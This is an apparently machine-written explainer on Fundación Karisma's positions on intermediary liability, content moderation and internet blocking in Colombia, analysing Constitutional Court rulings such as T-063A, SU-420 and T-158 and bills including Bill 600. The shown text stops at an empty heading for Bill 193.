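# Fundación Karisma on platform regulation, content moderation and intermediary liability

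## What is Fundación Karisma, and what rules govern online speech in Colombia?

Fundación Karisma is a Colombian civil society organisation that works on human rights and social justice in the use of digital technology. It studies identification systems, election software, surveillance, copyright, digital security and online expression. Its work on expression concerns internet intermediaries, the companies and services that carry, host, index or display material made by others. Disputes in this area are about when the law should hold an intermediary responsible for a user's post, who may order a post removed, and what the companies owe the people whose posts they take down.

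Carolina Botero led Karisma for more than ten years. Catalina Moreno Arocha and Juan Diego Castañeda became co-directors in February 2024, according to the organisation's annual report, *Informe de gestión 2024*, by Castañeda, Moreno Arocha and Rodríguez. The report describes a staff that combines legal and social research with technical expertise, because legal analysis alone will not show whether a proposed rule can work or what risks a technology carries.

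Karisma has no official powers and works by persuasion. It sends Congress comments on bills, speaks at public hearings, files opinions in court cases, writes to international bodies and publishes research. In its report for 2022, Karisma listed an intervention before the Constitutional Court in a challenge to article 48 of the Code of Security and Citizen Coexistence, comments on a cybersecurity decree that the Ministry of Information and Communications Technologies (MinTIC) had drafted, and a letter to a United Nations intergovernmental committee.

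Much of this work starts with reading bills. Castañeda and colleagues counted 54 bills that mentioned technology in the 2023–24 legislature, and already 75 in the 2024–25 legislature when they wrote. These counts overstate how much Congress was legislating about the internet, because some of the bills deal mainly with another problem and also add a duty for internet providers.

Karisma's income in 2024 was about US$727,000, two thirds of it from project and cooperation funds. Its funders included Google's Colombian subsidiary and Meta. The two categories of private funding that include them made up only 6% of income combined, but both companies have a direct interest in the liability rules Karisma comments on.

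### What an intermediary can do about a post

Suppose someone uploads a defamatory video. A viewer's internet provider holds no copy of the video, so it cannot delete it. It can only block its own subscribers from reaching an address. Most sites now encrypt their pages, so the provider can usually see which site a subscriber visits but not which page, and an order to block one video can cut off the whole site. A search engine can remove the link from its results, which makes the video harder to find but leaves it online for anyone who has the address. A social network or video host stores the file and controls its display, so it can delete the video, restrict it by age or country, show it to fewer people or suspend the uploader's account.

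When a platform takes such steps by its own decision and under its own rules, this is usually called content moderation. Intermediary liability, by contrast, is an intermediary's legal responsibility for what its users publish. A company can moderate a great deal without being liable for anything, and a court can order a user to delete a post without holding the company responsible. Colombia has no general statute on intermediary liability, so judges decide many of these questions case by case.

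The companies describe their role differently. In the case that led to *Sentencia T-158 de 2026* (2026), a ruling by Colombia's Constitutional Court (Corte Constitucional), Google LLC acknowledged that it owns YouTube and can remove videos and suspend accounts. But it argued that, as an intermediary, it was not responsible for users' content, that removing the content would be censorship, and that the courts should judge it. YouTube had already removed a video in the dispute after a privacy complaint. Dailymotion, a French video host, told the Court that it does not review uploads in advance but deletes material once it receives a valid notice with the exact web address. It had deleted one video and made a digital fingerprint of the file to block re-uploads.

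### When the state may limit speech

Article 20 of the Colombian Constitution guarantees freedom of expression and prohibits censorship. Colombia is also bound by the American Convention on Human Rights, a regional treaty that the Inter-American Court of Human Rights interprets. Article 13 of the Convention forbids prior censorship, which stops expression before it circulates, such as a rule that an official must approve every video before it goes online. The article does allow subsequent liability, which applies after publication, so an order to correct a false accusation that has already been published may be lawful.

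The Corte Constitucional works from four presumptions in favour of the speaker. Three can be rebutted with good enough reasons: that the Constitution covers every expression, that expression prevails when it collides with another right, and that any restriction is unconstitutional until strict review shows otherwise. The priority of expression over other rights does not apply to openly discriminatory statements. The fourth presumption, that censorship is incompatible with freedom of expression, cannot be rebutted. The Court describes censorship as something state rules and officials do, so Google stretches the word when it calls its own removals censorship.

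To decide whether a restriction is acceptable, judges use the three-part test, which the Inter-American Court developed from article 13.2 of the Convention. A restriction has to pass every part:

- A law must already define the limit precisely and clearly.
- The limit must serve an aim that the Convention permits: the rights or reputation of others, national security, public order, or public health or morals.
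- The limit must be necessary in a democratic society, which means that it is suited to the aim, that no less restrictive measure would do, and that the harm to expression is proportionate to the gain.

A law against "annoying" posts would fail the first part because nobody could tell in advance what it covered. A clear law against publishing a private person's address might pass the first two parts but fail the last if it punished a single mistaken post with prison.

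Some speech falls outside this protection altogether. The standard Colombian list comes from the Constitutional Court's ruling T-391 of 2007, which Karisma and three other organisations quote in CELE, FLIP, El Veinte and Fundación Karisma's *Concepto solicitado por la Corte Constitucional* (2025). It has four categories:

- propaganda in favour of war;
- advocacy of national, racial, religious or other hatred that constitutes incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence against any person or group;
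- child pornography;
- direct and public incitement to genocide.

The Court added in 2007 that judges must follow the definitions strictly, so that the list does not cover legitimate speech. Most of the later disagreement concerns the category of hatred, because it covers incitement to discrimination and hostility as well as to violence.

### The case of Daniela against Marcos

"Daniela" and "Marcos" are the pseudonyms in the public version of ruling T-158. In October 2024 Daniela filed a tutela, a Colombian court action for the quick protection of a fundamental right. Marcos had published videos on YouTube and Instagram in which he accused her of fraud, called her a sex worker and said he felt like slapping her. He also showed her home, her phone number and a record of her enrolment in subsidised health care. She asked for removal, a retraction, an apology and damages.

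A tutela against another private person is not always available. In *Sentencia SU420/19* (2019), the Constitutional Court told judges to examine in each case whether the person is defenceless against a post, for instance because she cannot report it on the platform. It also told them to consider who is speaking, about whom, how, and with what impact. Two lower courts rejected Daniela's claim on that basis. One judge noted that a video had only 663 views and 35 comments. Daniela objected that the protection of her good name should not depend on audience figures. The Constitutional Court selected the case for review in March 2025 and invited outside organisations to give opinions in June.

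Karisma answered on 7 July 2025, jointly with FLIP, a Colombian press freedom foundation; El Veinte, a Colombian group that defends free expression; and CELE, a research centre on free expression at the University of Palermo in Argentina. The four organisations concluded that the posts were, in principle, protected by freedom of expression. Here, "protected" means only that the burden is on whoever wants to restrict the post, not that the speaker will escape the consequences.

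Their argument relies on two paragraphs of article 13. Article 13.5 requires states to prohibit advocacy of hatred that constitutes incitement to violence or to similar illegal action. Article 13.2 allows states to impose liability for other speech after it is expressed, if the restriction passes the three-part test. A discriminatory insult that does not incite violence therefore falls under 13.2, and a court may still order a correction or a civil or administrative penalty. Some intolerant speech should not be punished by law at all, and the state should respond to it with education and public information.

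The organisations classified Marcos's posts using the six factors of the Rabat Plan of Action, a United Nations document on incitement to hatred: the social and political context, the speaker's standing, the intention, the content and form, the reach, and the likelihood that the speech will lead to action against its target. They found no direct, deliberate and effective incitement to violence against Daniela and asked the Court to analyse the case under article 13.2, with privacy and reputation as possible grounds for liability.

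They also told the Court that its idea of hate speech was broader than the inter-American one. In ruling SU-355 of 2019, the Court had defined hate speech partly by its capacity to cause harm, an element that the organisations said does not exist in the inter-American system. Since 2007 it had also treated incitement to discrimination or hostility in the same way as incitement to violence. In ruling C-317 of 2024, it added speech that does violence to women for being women, or that perpetuates stereotypes of their inferiority in order to keep them out of politics or public life. The organisations feared that judges would come to punish satire and harsh criticism over hypothetical harm. They cited reports by the group Article 19 that people in Mexico had used rules on political violence against women to censor criticism of female politicians.

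The comparison is sound as a reading of article 13.5, but it leaves out part of the Court's case. Colombia is also a party to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, whose article 20 covers incitement to discrimination and hostility. The organisations acknowledge this but argue that the Convention sets a stricter standard for restrictions. Their opinion is not quite consistent, because an earlier passage describes the Covenant's wider wording as in line with the inter-American reading of article 13.5.

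The Corte Constitucional decided the case in Daniela's favour on 1 June 2026. Its Third Review Chamber held that Marcos had engaged in misogynist hate speech and declined to balance his freedom of expression against her rights. The Court reasoned that balancing applies only to speech that has initial protection, which prohibited speech lacks. It relied on C-317 of 2024, the ruling that the organisations had criticised.

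The judges saw far more material than the organisations did. The organisations based their opinion on an anonymised court order with a handful of quoted phrases and no links, and they warned that they could not reach a complete view on that information. The Court added eleven videos and a set of images to the file, and counted more than 17 publications between 2023 and 2025, including montages of Daniela's face on half-naked bodies and directions for finding leaked intimate videos of her. The ruling is therefore weak evidence that Karisma misjudged the phrases it saw.

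The legal disagreement remains despite the difference in facts. The Court cited several remarks as incitement to violence, including Marcos's wish to see a video titled "everyone hates Daniela", his talk of bullying her on his channel, and a warning that she should expect what was coming. The warning is a threat, but it is hard to find a call for other people to attack her in these remarks, and they would probably not count as incitement under the narrow reading of article 13.5. The Court made a better argument when it held that sexual humiliation of this kind drives women out of online debate, so allowing it also reduces expression.

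Marcos might well have lost under the organisations' approach too. The Court separately found that he had violated Daniela's rights to privacy, to her image and to the protection of her personal data, and those findings do not depend on the hate speech label. The label will matter more in a later case where someone has written offensively about a woman in public life but has not leaked anything or threatened anyone.

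The Court ordered Marcos to delete the material and anything similar within 48 hours, to retract the accusation of fraud and to apologise. It also warned him not to publish anything of the same kind again. The organisations had cited an earlier ruling, T-242 of 2022, which requires a judge's remedies to pass the three-part test, but the Court did not work through the test when it set out these orders. The test would have been most useful for the broad wording about similar and future posts.

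The Court came closer to what Karisma and its partners had advised on other remedies. It refused damages, which they had opposed because easy awards in tutela cases would encourage people to sue to silence critics. It again urged Congress to legislate on digital violence against women, although the organisations had thought a new appeal unwise while bills were pending.

They had also asked the Court not to make platforms monitor posts for gender-based violence. They argued that companies moderate largely with automated tools that are bad at judging context, and that a company that fears a penalty will remove lawful posts to be safe. A company would also have to scan every post to find the ones it is looking for. The Court did not impose a monitoring duty, but it invited the platforms to open a visible channel for reporting digital gender violence and to name misogyny in their hate speech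 rules.

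## Why does Karisma oppose making intermediaries liable for what users post?

Karisma's main reason, which it repeated in Daniela's case, is that a company that fears liability will delete lawful posts to be safe. Botero Cabrera and Gaitán Bohórquez (2017) made this argument in *Intervención dentro del Incidente de Nulidad contra la Sentencia T-063 A*, when they asked the Constitutional Court to annul one of its own rulings. At the time, Carolina Botero Cabrera led Karisma and Julio César Gaitán Bohórquez directed the internet centre at the Universidad del Rosario in Bogotá.

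### The blog about a furniture business

On 30 January 2014 someone opened an anonymous blog on Blogger, Google's blog-hosting service, to warn people against a furniture business called Muebles Caquetá. The blogger wrote that the owner took customers' money in advance and then disappeared. The owner said that this was false, that nobody was investigating him, and that in two years no one had commented on the blog about the alleged fraud. He asked Google three times to delete the blog, but Google refused because the blog did not break its rules.

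The owner filed a tutela against Google. A Bogotá judge rejected it on 1 August 2016 because Google provided the tool but did not produce the content. In February 2017 a three-judge chamber of the Corte Constitucional (2017) ruled for him in T-063A, reasoning that honour and reputation are closely linked to human dignity.

The chamber's ruling reached well beyond this one blog. Botero Marino and Cortés Castillo (2017), in *Amicus curiae in the nullity suit against judgment T-063A of 2017*, quoted two inconsistent instructions from it. In its reasoning, the chamber told Google to remove anonymous defamatory blogs without a court order whenever the person attacked could not answer on equal terms. In its formal orders, it required this only for new anonymous blogs that attacked the same man in the same or similar terms. Even the narrower instruction required Google to look for such blogs and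 decide which were similar enough. The chamber also ordered Google to register with MinTIC as a telecommunications provider, and MinTIC to write national rules to protect internet users from defamatory posts.

### Why a blog host is an intermediary too

With no statute in place, the Constitutional Court had already decided two cases in favour of intermediaries, both about Google's search engine. In T-040 of 2013, the Court found that Google could not control or correct what other people had written. In T-277 of 2015, a woman asked the Court to make the newspaper El Tiempo delete a story that linked her to human trafficking and clear it from Google's results (Corte Constitucional, 2015). The Court reasoned that making intermediaries liable would turn them into censors of what their users share.

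In T-063A the chamber treated only search engines as intermediaries, which left Blogger outside this protection. Botero Cabrera and Gaitán Bohórquez replied that the term describes an activity, not a type of company. They used an OECD definition that covers hosting as well as search. The same company can therefore be an intermediary in one activity and not in another. The Colombian operator Claro, for example, is an intermediary when it connects a subscriber to the internet, but not when it sells its own film service. By this definition, Google is an intermediary when it runs either its search engine or Blogger, because it helps people find or publish content that it didn't write.

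They also relied on a 2011 joint declaration by four international experts on freedom of expression, which the Court had quoted in T-277. The declaration protects companies that only provide technical services such as access, search or caching, unless they specifically intervene in the content or refuse to obey a court order to remove it. Botero Cabrera and Gaitán Bohórquez concluded that the Court had to give blog hosts the same immunity. That conclusion goes too far, because under the declaration states should only consider full protection for other intermediaries. The declaration does set a minimum for these intermediaries, which is that states should not make them monitor users' posts or subject them to out-of-court removal rules that protect expression too little. T-063A fell below that minimum in both respects.

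### How each model changes what a company does

Suppose the furniture seller tells Google that the blog is false, and Google cannot know who is right. Google's response depends on the liability rule.

Under **strict liability**, Google would have to pay for a defamatory blog even if it didn't know the blog existed. The law often treats dangerous activities this way, making whoever runs them pay for any damage, even if they did nothing wrong. Deleting the blog after a complaint would be too late to avoid liability, so Google would have to check posts before publication or accept only users it trusted. Botero Cabrera and Gaitán Bohórquez found little support for this model outside academic writing.

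Safe harbours protect a company that meets certain conditions. In the private version, **notice and takedown**, Google keeps its immunity if it removes the blog once it learns that the content may be illegal. It loses almost nothing by deleting the blog and risks a lawsuit by keeping it. If the blog earns Google one dollar and losing in court would cost 10,000 dollars, a company that considers only money will delete the blog unless the chance of losing is below 1 in 10,000. It would delete a truthful warning about a dishonest seller as readily as a lie, and its calculation would leave out the customers whom the warning would have helped.

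In an **administrative safe harbour**, a public authority decides which posts Google must remove. Google keeps its immunity until the authority decides, so it no longer has a reason to delete doubtful posts in advance. Botero Cabrera and Gaitán Bohórquez objected that these procedures are expensive and let technical staff settle conflicts between fundamental rights. They thought societies accept such procedures more readily when vulnerable people need protection. Colombia's procedure, which the police and MinTIC run, deals with child sexual abuse material.

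Under a **judicial safe harbour**, an intermediary such as Google stays immune as long as it follows the procedure and obeys the judge. Canada and Chile have versions of this for copyright. In Canada's "notice and notice" system, the intermediary forwards the complaint to the user, who can choose to take the material down. If the user refuses, the person complaining has to go to court. In Chile, the complaint goes directly to a judge.

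**Full immunity** applies under section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act, which does not treat a provider as the publisher of what someone else posts. The immunity covers defamation but not copyright. Google would have no legal reason to delete the furniture blog, even if the accusations were plainly false. Botero Cabrera and Gaitán Bohórquez noted that this model encourages innovation but that critics object to the lack of duties on companies.

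They rated Canada's and Chile's systems the most protective of speakers because a judge weighs the rights of both sides and the company gains nothing by deleting lawful material. A person with a good complaint may prefer notice and takedown, which can remove a harmful post without the cost of a lawsuit. Both systems also deal with copyright, where a judge can often compare the copy with the original. In a defamation case, the judge has to find out whether an accusation is true, which takes longer, but a company is badly placed to do it.

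A judge's order to block content can end up blocking much more than intended. In 2007, a Brazilian court order meant to stop the spread of a sex video of the model Daniela Cicarelli cut Brazil off from all of YouTube for days. In Argentina, a court order to block a site called Leakymails temporarily took down hundreds of other sites. Botero Cabrera and Gaitán Bohórquez cited both cases to warn about the side effects of controlling content through intermediaries. Because judges issued both orders, the cases are stronger evidence that orders should be precise than that judges should make the decisions.

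Supporters of intermediary liability could point out that the law often makes businesses police other people's conduct. For example, it penalises shopkeepers who sell alcohol to children, and few people object. Botero Cabrera and Gaitán Bohórquez accepted that the comparison was fair and the aim legitimate, but answered that removing a video has more lasting and global effects than refusing someone a beer. Their argument that companies lack legal competence is a stronger answer, because a shopkeeper only has to check a customer's age, while Google would have to investigate whether a stranger in Bogotá had cheated his customers.

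### The anonymous author

Botero Cabrera and Gaitán Bohórquez also objected to the chamber's treatment of anonymity as cowardly and harmful. Many people can say what they think only if others do not know who they are. They cited David Kaye, then the United Nations special rapporteur on freedom of expression, who had written that restrictions on anonymity must be lawful, necessary and proportionate. Kaye had also connected anonymity to liability. A site that may be held liable for anonymous comments can demand real names or remove the comments, and small independent media are the least able to afford filtering.

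Botero Marino and Cortés Castillo gave the Colombian example of a politician who disliked the cartoons of "Vladdo", who signs with a pseudonym. Without going to court, the politician could have asked every intermediary to remove them. Catalina Botero Marino, a former special rapporteur for freedom of expression in the inter-American system, is a different person from Karisma's then director.

Both briefs distinguished an author the public cannot identify from one nobody can reach. Blogger users register an email address, so Google could have told the author about the case and given them a chance to defend the blog. The chamber had not tried this before it ruled.

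The Court later tried this, asking Google in November 2018 for the author's details. Google supplied a name and an email address. The Court wrote to that address on 3 December and received no answer. This supports the claim that a court can contact an anonymous author without making everyone else publish under their real name. But the idea has a limit, because the furniture seller still had no opponent. The silence is weak evidence about how authors usually react, because the blog was almost five years old and Google had already taken it down.

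### What became of T-063A

The full Constitutional Court (Corte Constitucional) annulled the ruling in May 2018 at the request of Google and MinTIC. Its *Comunicado No. 17* (2018) lists the matters the chamber had failed to examine, including the constitutional ban on censorship and the removal of content without a court order. The Court also found that Google could not carry out the monitoring duty, because no single rule separates offensive posts from acceptable ones.

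Judge Alberto Rojas Ríos dissented in part. He argued that judges had examined the furniture blog and ordered its removal themselves, so they had not given Google the power to censor it. Google had already complied, and he thought annulling the order set back the seller's rights for no reason. He was right that this order differed from the general duty to find and delete other blogs, but the chamber had made it without hearing the author, which was a good reason to reopen it.

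The full Court replaced T-063A in September 2019 with SU-420, which also decided three disputes over posts on Facebook and YouTube. The Corte Constitucional held that intermediaries are not responsible for what their users publish. It called anonymity an essential part of freedom of expression, but not an absolute right. It also set out a sequence for disputes between individuals:

1. The person affected asks the author to remove or correct the post.
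2. The person complains to the platform, if its rules cover that kind of post.
3. The judge checks that the dispute is serious enough for a tutela and tries to notify the author.
4. If the author cannot or will not comply with a removal order, the judge may direct it to the platform.

The platform takes part in the case because it can carry out the order, and the judge does not hold it responsible for the harm. The judge may also order a provisional removal before the final decision. General orders to block or remove content are forbidden as censorship.

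In another of the disputes, a musician had spent more than seven years attacking a board member of Sayco, a Colombian music rights society, on social media. The Court gave the musician three days to delete the posts. If he had not done so within a month, a lower judge was to identify the posts by their electronic address and, if necessary, order Facebook and Google to remove them.

Even this procedure can restrict lawful speech. According to the Corte Constitucional's *Comunicado No. 35* (2019), Judge Alejandro Linares Cantillo objected that the musician had to delete every message referring to the board member, including any that violated no rights. The order to avoid similar conduct in future might also prevent the musician from mentioning the board member again.

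The Court issued no order in the furniture seller's case because the blog was gone. According to a notice at its address, Google had removed it after a legal request. The seller therefore got the result he wanted through a ruling that the Court later annulled, and the Court never decided whether the accusations were true.

The main rule still holds. In Daniela's case in 2026, the Court directed its removal order at Marcos, not the platforms. But it has also begun to describe the companies as more than neutral carriers. In T-256 of 2025, the Corte Constitucional (2025) called social networks a digital public forum that companies run in their own economic interest, and held that the companies have a duty to maximise free expression. This helps users whose posts a company removes, but it is separate from liability for the posts a company leaves online.

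Congress has still not passed a general statute, so new disputes keep reaching the judges. CELE's *Amicus Curiae en la revisión de acción de tutela* (2026) is a brief in one of them, César Augusto Lorduy Maldonado's tutela against the social network X and others. Gaitán Bohórquez was among those who presented the brief.

### What the copyright cases add

The 2017 brief explained why notice and takedown is likely to lead to the removal of lawful posts, but it did not measure how often this happens. Karisma looked for examples in "Internet is Your Passion", a study of copyright enforcement under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the US statute that created the best-known notice and takedown system. The statute affects Colombians because many of the platforms they use are American.

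For example, Twitter suspended the account of Yeimis Echeverry, a football fan, under this system. Losing an account is a much heavier penalty than losing one post because the user also loses access to their followers and everything else they have published there.

Karisma also documented talks that YouTube's Content ID had silenced. This automated system compares uploaded videos with recordings supplied by copyright owners. It can recognise music in a talk, but it cannot reliably determine whether the speaker had a legal right to use it. YouTube built Content ID voluntarily, and it works without the formal legal complaint that notice and takedown requires. The silenced talks are therefore direct evidence about automated enforcement but only indirect evidence about the DMCA.

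Cases like these show that the harm Karisma describes does happen and how it affects people. They don't show how common it is, because they were collected as examples of wrongful removal. Estimating that would require taking a random sample of complaints and checking how many concerned lawful material. The cases also provide little evidence about defamation, where there is usually no recording for a machine to match.

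Botero Cabrera and Gaitán Bohórquez left a safeguard out of their criticism of the DMCA. A user can send a counter-notice, and the platform can then restore the material unless the complainant sues. This weakens the claim that the user has no due process, although the material is offline in the meantime and the user must be willing to risk a lawsuit in the United States.

### The case for a stronger duty

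The no-liability rule is hardest to defend to someone in the furniture seller's position. He could not confront the author, ask for a correction or claim damages, and the only company able to help had refused three times. Peralta (2020), in *Search Engines in Colombia*, used his case to argue that the Constitutional Court's approach to search engines had failed to protect privacy, reputation and honour. Full immunity would have left him with even less protection. CRC, the communications regulator, told the Court about *Zeran v. America Online*, an American case in which Section 230 protected the internet company AOL when a man sued it for being slow to remove an anonymous user's defamatory messages.

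Karisma's preferred system does give such a person a remedy, because a judge can order the company to remove the post even if its author never appears. Whether this is good enough depends largely on speed. The first judge in the furniture case ruled in less than two weeks, from 19 July to 1 August 2016, so a court order need not take years. But that judge thought Google had no duty to act, and the final ruling came more than three years later. Since SU-420, a judge in the same position can order removal without finding Google at fault. People who cannot afford legal help or do not know about the tutela may still get no remedy.

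Observacom, a Latin American organisation that studies media and internet regulation, makes a different criticism, arguing that the largest platforms are gatekeepers and need special rules. Botero Cabrera and Gaitán Bohórquez had warned against turning companies into guardians of what users say, but Observacom argues that the largest ones already have that power. They decide what billions of people see, so a rule written for passive hosts does not fit them well. In SU-420 the Court acknowledged that platforms play an active part by building a business on users' data, yet it also said that they have no control over what users post. Platforms do not control what users write, but they have much more control over how many people see it.

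Karisma said in 2021 that the no-liability rule is not absolute. The 2017 brief had already accepted that a company loses its protection if it intervenes in the content or disobeys a court order. The first exception is hard to apply to a modern platform. If recommending a post to millions of people counts as intervening, the largest companies would lose their immunity for much of what they show. Otherwise, they keep the same protection as a small blog host despite having far more influence over who gets heard.

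Special rules for large platforms do not have to include liability for individual posts. A law could require platforms to explain removals, hear appeals and publish data about their decisions, and penalise them if they fail to. Such a law would be consistent with Karisma's main objection to liability, because a company would gain nothing by deleting a lawful post. The furniture seller would still need a judge, though, if the company heard his appeal and refused to remove the blog.

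## Which blocking powers and bills has Karisma opposed, and on what grounds?

In Colombia, judges can make online content inaccessible, and some government agencies also order internet providers to block websites. Since 2021, several bills have proposed giving officials more power over what people see online. Karisma objects on technical grounds, because a provider often cannot block one page without blocking everything around it, and on legal grounds, because many of the proposals did not define what they prohibited.

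### The order to block two addresses

In 2021 the Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio (SIC), the consumer protection authority, ordered internet providers to block two specific web addresses, with MinTIC's help. According to Fundación Karisma's *Comentarios al proyecto de ley n. 600* (2021), the SIC had to change the order after many complaints because providers usually cannot see individual pages and could comply only by blocking whole websites.

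The order was probably the one that affected the digital library archive.org and the site ghostbin.co. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2021* (2021), a survey by a US organisation that monitors political rights, cites civil society reports that at least one provider temporarily blocked both sites in May 2021, reportedly on a government agency's order. Karisma later named the SIC as the agency behind the archive.org block.

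An agency may still have a reason to turn to internet providers, since a foreign website can ignore a Colombian order. Blocking makes most sense when the site's operator refuses to act or can't be found. *Cortes y bloqueos de internet en América Latina* (Nájera, García Aguilar and colleagues, 2026), a study Karisma published, recommends that authorities make blocking orders public, let people have them reviewed, and address whoever is responsible for the page or content, or an intermediary. It also asks companies not to carry out orders with disproportionate effects, but a provider that refuses an order may face a penalty.

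### Which grounds for blocking exist?

In its *Submission to study on social media, search, and freedom of expression* (January 2018), Fundación Karisma told David Kaye, the United Nations rapporteur, that child sexual abuse material was the only legal basis for blocking content in Colombia. MinTIC keeps lists of addresses for this material on an online platform, and its *Bloqueo de URL con material de abuso sexual infantil (MASI)* instructs providers to request a username and password by email to consult them. Karisma accepts that such extreme harm can justify exceptional measures, but it considers blocking by providers very ineffective.

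Providers block content for more reasons than the 2018 statement gives. Even then, ETB, Bogotá's telecommunications company, listed court orders and spam as further reasons in its published figures, which Karisma quoted in the same submission. The larger exception is unauthorised gambling sites, which Coljuegos, the state body that regulates games of chance, orders providers to block.

These orders have also cut off sites that have little to do with gambling. Fundación Karisma (2024) told the Senate that Coljuegos orders had led to blocks on all of Tumblr and Reddit, and on the British newspaper The Independent and a Bitcoin site. Karisma recorded the Reddit block on 3 June 2024. The next day the news site Enter.co reported that the providers Movistar and Claro had restored access, according to the references in Freedom House's country report.

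In October 2024 Karisma created the OONI test *test bitcoin.com and independet.co.uk en colombia* (2024), a link that let people with the OONI Probe app check whether they could reach the two sites. Karisma wrote in the test's description that the sites were blocked for illegal betting, although neither was a betting site.

These cases look more like careless enforcement than political censorship. Freedom House found no apparent blocking of political, religious or social websites in its report for the year to May 2024, though the gambling blocks continued. A careless order can still keep millions of people from reading a newspaper or a forum, and they may be unable to find out who issued it.

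Karisma has since changed its description of the law. Nájera and colleagues wrote that Coljuegos has had blocking powers for years, but that the legal framework is not clear or precise enough and does not sufficiently protect rights. This criticism is more accurate than the 2018 claim that no other legal ground existed, and easier to connect to the three-part test, which requires a precise law as well as a legitimate aim.

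Even the rules on child abuse material may be open to misuse. In a complaint that the CRC quoted, a user said that the provider Súper Redes had blocked archive.org, citing Law 679 of 2001 and Decree 1524 of 2002, which protect children from illegal content. The user argued that no court or authority had ordered the block. If so, the provider used a law with a narrow purpose to block a general library, but a single complaint is not enough to establish this.

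For the 2017 edition of *¿Dónde están mis datos?* ("Where is my data?"), Karisma reviewed the public commitments of Colombia's seven largest internet providers to find out how they handled blocking. Karisma reported that all seven said they blocked child sexual abuse material, but only one explained its procedure in detail, and none offered a way to appeal mistakes. Only ETB published figures on blocking requests from third parties.

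The review measured only what companies published, and Karisma acknowledged that it had not studied how ETB applied its own terms. The results date from 2017, and Fundación Karisma's *Impacto K 2022* (2023) lists a later study of how committed internet providers are to human rights, so the 2017 results should not be taken to describe the companies' current policies.

### The connection failures of 2021

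It is much harder to tell whether someone has deliberately cut a city's internet connection than whether a website has been blocked. The question of deliberate cuts arose during the national strike, the mass protests that began on 28 April 2021 over a tax reform. Protesters used their phones to broadcast clashes with the police, and many reported that their connections failed.

The best-known failure occurred in Cali, from about 4.30 p.m. on 4 May until early the next morning. NetBlocks, a British group that monitors internet access, confirmed it. Police allegedly shot three young men dead that night in the Siloé district, where residents also reported outages. A photographer said Siloé had once had no signal for five hours. He also said he had seen a vehicle with a large antenna, but he had no picture of it.

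In Karisma's report on the protests, Parra and Botero (2021) found no proof that the state had ordered a shutdown. They listed other possible causes, including power cuts, damaged equipment and overloaded networks. They nevertheless described the interruptions as selective and illegal in the heading of their section on Cali, which goes further than this evidence. They made a stronger case that the authorities had a duty to investigate and explain what had happened. Security agencies had discretionary powers to jam mobile signals, and the public could not tell whether they had used them.

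Karisma raised internet outages and disproportionate blocking orders with the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights before the Commission visited Colombia. Several other organisations also signed its submission, *Información adicional sobre la situación en Colombia de los derechos humanos* (2021). According to Parra and Botero, the Commission raised both subjects with the government in July. Karisma later requested a hearing on the outages (*Solicitud audiencia cortes de internet Colombia*, 2022).

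In ruling T-372 of September 2023, the Constitutional Court affirmed a right to internet access during protests. Karisma describes the ruling as the result of its own warnings in 2021. The ruling gives protesters a legal basis for demanding a connection, but it does not settle what caused the internet failure in Cali.

### Bill 600 and the commission on harmful content

MinTIC promoted House Bill 600 of 2021 as a way to prevent violations of children's rights online. The bill would have created a commission to define what content was harmful or "potentially" harmful to children and adolescents. The commission could then have ordered filtering and blocking, and intermediaries that failed to comply would have faced penalties.

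Article 14 went further, prohibiting internet service providers from hosting material or links that might harm children's rights. It made them responsible for such content and required them to review it, filter it and stop it from circulating. Most of this makes little sense for a company that only connects people to the internet and does not store their posts. Karisma also pointed out that the article contradicted the Constitutional Court's rule in SU-420 that intermediaries are not responsible for what users publish.

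Karisma argued that the commission would be a censorship committee whoever sat on it, because the flaw was in its task. MinTIC could have answered some criticism by adding judges, academics or child protection experts, but they, like officials, would have had to divide speech into acceptable and harmful categories for everyone under 18, even though a video that is unsuitable for a two-year-old may be useful to a girl of 17.

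Karisma said the same about judicial review, whether before or after an order, and about replacing a list of prohibited content with a list of criteria. This overstates the case, because a judge could at least correct an order against a sex education site, and clear criteria would make mistakes easier to challenge. But neither change would have solved the technical problem in article 14, or made clear to providers what "potentially" harmful meant while they waited for a ruling.

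The system for child sexual abuse material also depends on officials who list addresses, and Karisma does not reject it outright. It differs from Bill 600 in covering only a narrow category of illegal material. The breadth of the bill's categories is therefore a better objection than the existence of a commission.

Another problem was that some versions of the bill defined a communications medium so broadly that anyone who made content for the internet would have had a traditional broadcaster's duties. Unlike a television channel, a teenager who posts a video has no editor to check it first. A platform that had to act as that editor would need to review posts before publication, which would amount to prior censorship.

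As an alternative, Karisma pointed to the May 2021 recommendations on children in the digital environment from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. These treat online dangers as risks to manage according to a child's age, maturity and circumstances, and they include digital literacy for children and parents. Alcohol advertising and sexual material, for example, need different responses. Education can plausibly prepare a 15-year-old for misleading advertising, but it does less for a child whose parents are absent or are themselves the danger, so it cannot replace removing abuse material.

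Karisma also complained that MinTIC had rushed the bill. The House committee held no public hearing before the first debate, and people invited to later hearings had no official text to discuss. In August 2021, after the bill had passed its first debate, Karisma asked the committee to shelve it and start again. The bill's final outcome is unclear.

### The mental health bill

A mental health bill (014 of 2023 in the House and 029 of 2024 in the Senate) raised similar problems. Article 8 dealt with public education about mental health, but as the bill moved through Congress, legislators added powers over "virtual platforms", and the CRC, which regulates television, radio and telecommunications, asked for broader ones.

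The CRC's proposed text would have let it set rules for codes of conduct on platforms and social networks accessible from Colombia. The rules were meant to reduce children's exposure to content that damaged their "psychosocial wellbeing" or their physical and moral integrity, and companies that ignored them could face penalties. Karisma supported protecting children but objected that the bill did not define these terms or say how the penalties would work. The CRC might have to examine individual posts to decide whether a platform had complied.

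The scale of the task would be new to the CRC. It supervises a limited number of broadcasters and telecommunications companies, while "platforms" could include anything from a shopping site to Wikimedia, the non-profit behind Wikipedia. Karisma noted that the government's cost estimate covered health campaigns but not the staff and equipment the CRC would need.

Two of Karisma's arguments were procedural. The Constitution reserves changes to the structure of the national administration for bills that the government proposes or endorses, and Karisma argued that new powers for the CRC fell under this rule. It also said that Congress should regulate online speech only through a statutory law, which needs a special majority and review by the Constitutional Court before it takes effect. Karisma acknowledged that the Court interprets this requirement narrowly, since almost any law affects some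 fundamental right. Its case was strongest against the open-ended power to decide which content was inappropriate.

Karisma also objected when a later version of article 8 recognised "self-regulation" by private companies, and it asked senators to delete the term. It feared that television and telecommunications companies would use this wording to escape rules the CRC already enforced, and that private interests would prevail over users' rights. When Karisma sent its comments on 26 November 2024, the bill was awaiting its last debate, in the full Senate. In June 2025 it became Law 2460, which amended Colombia's 2013 mental health law.

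### Bill 193, "Internet Solidario"

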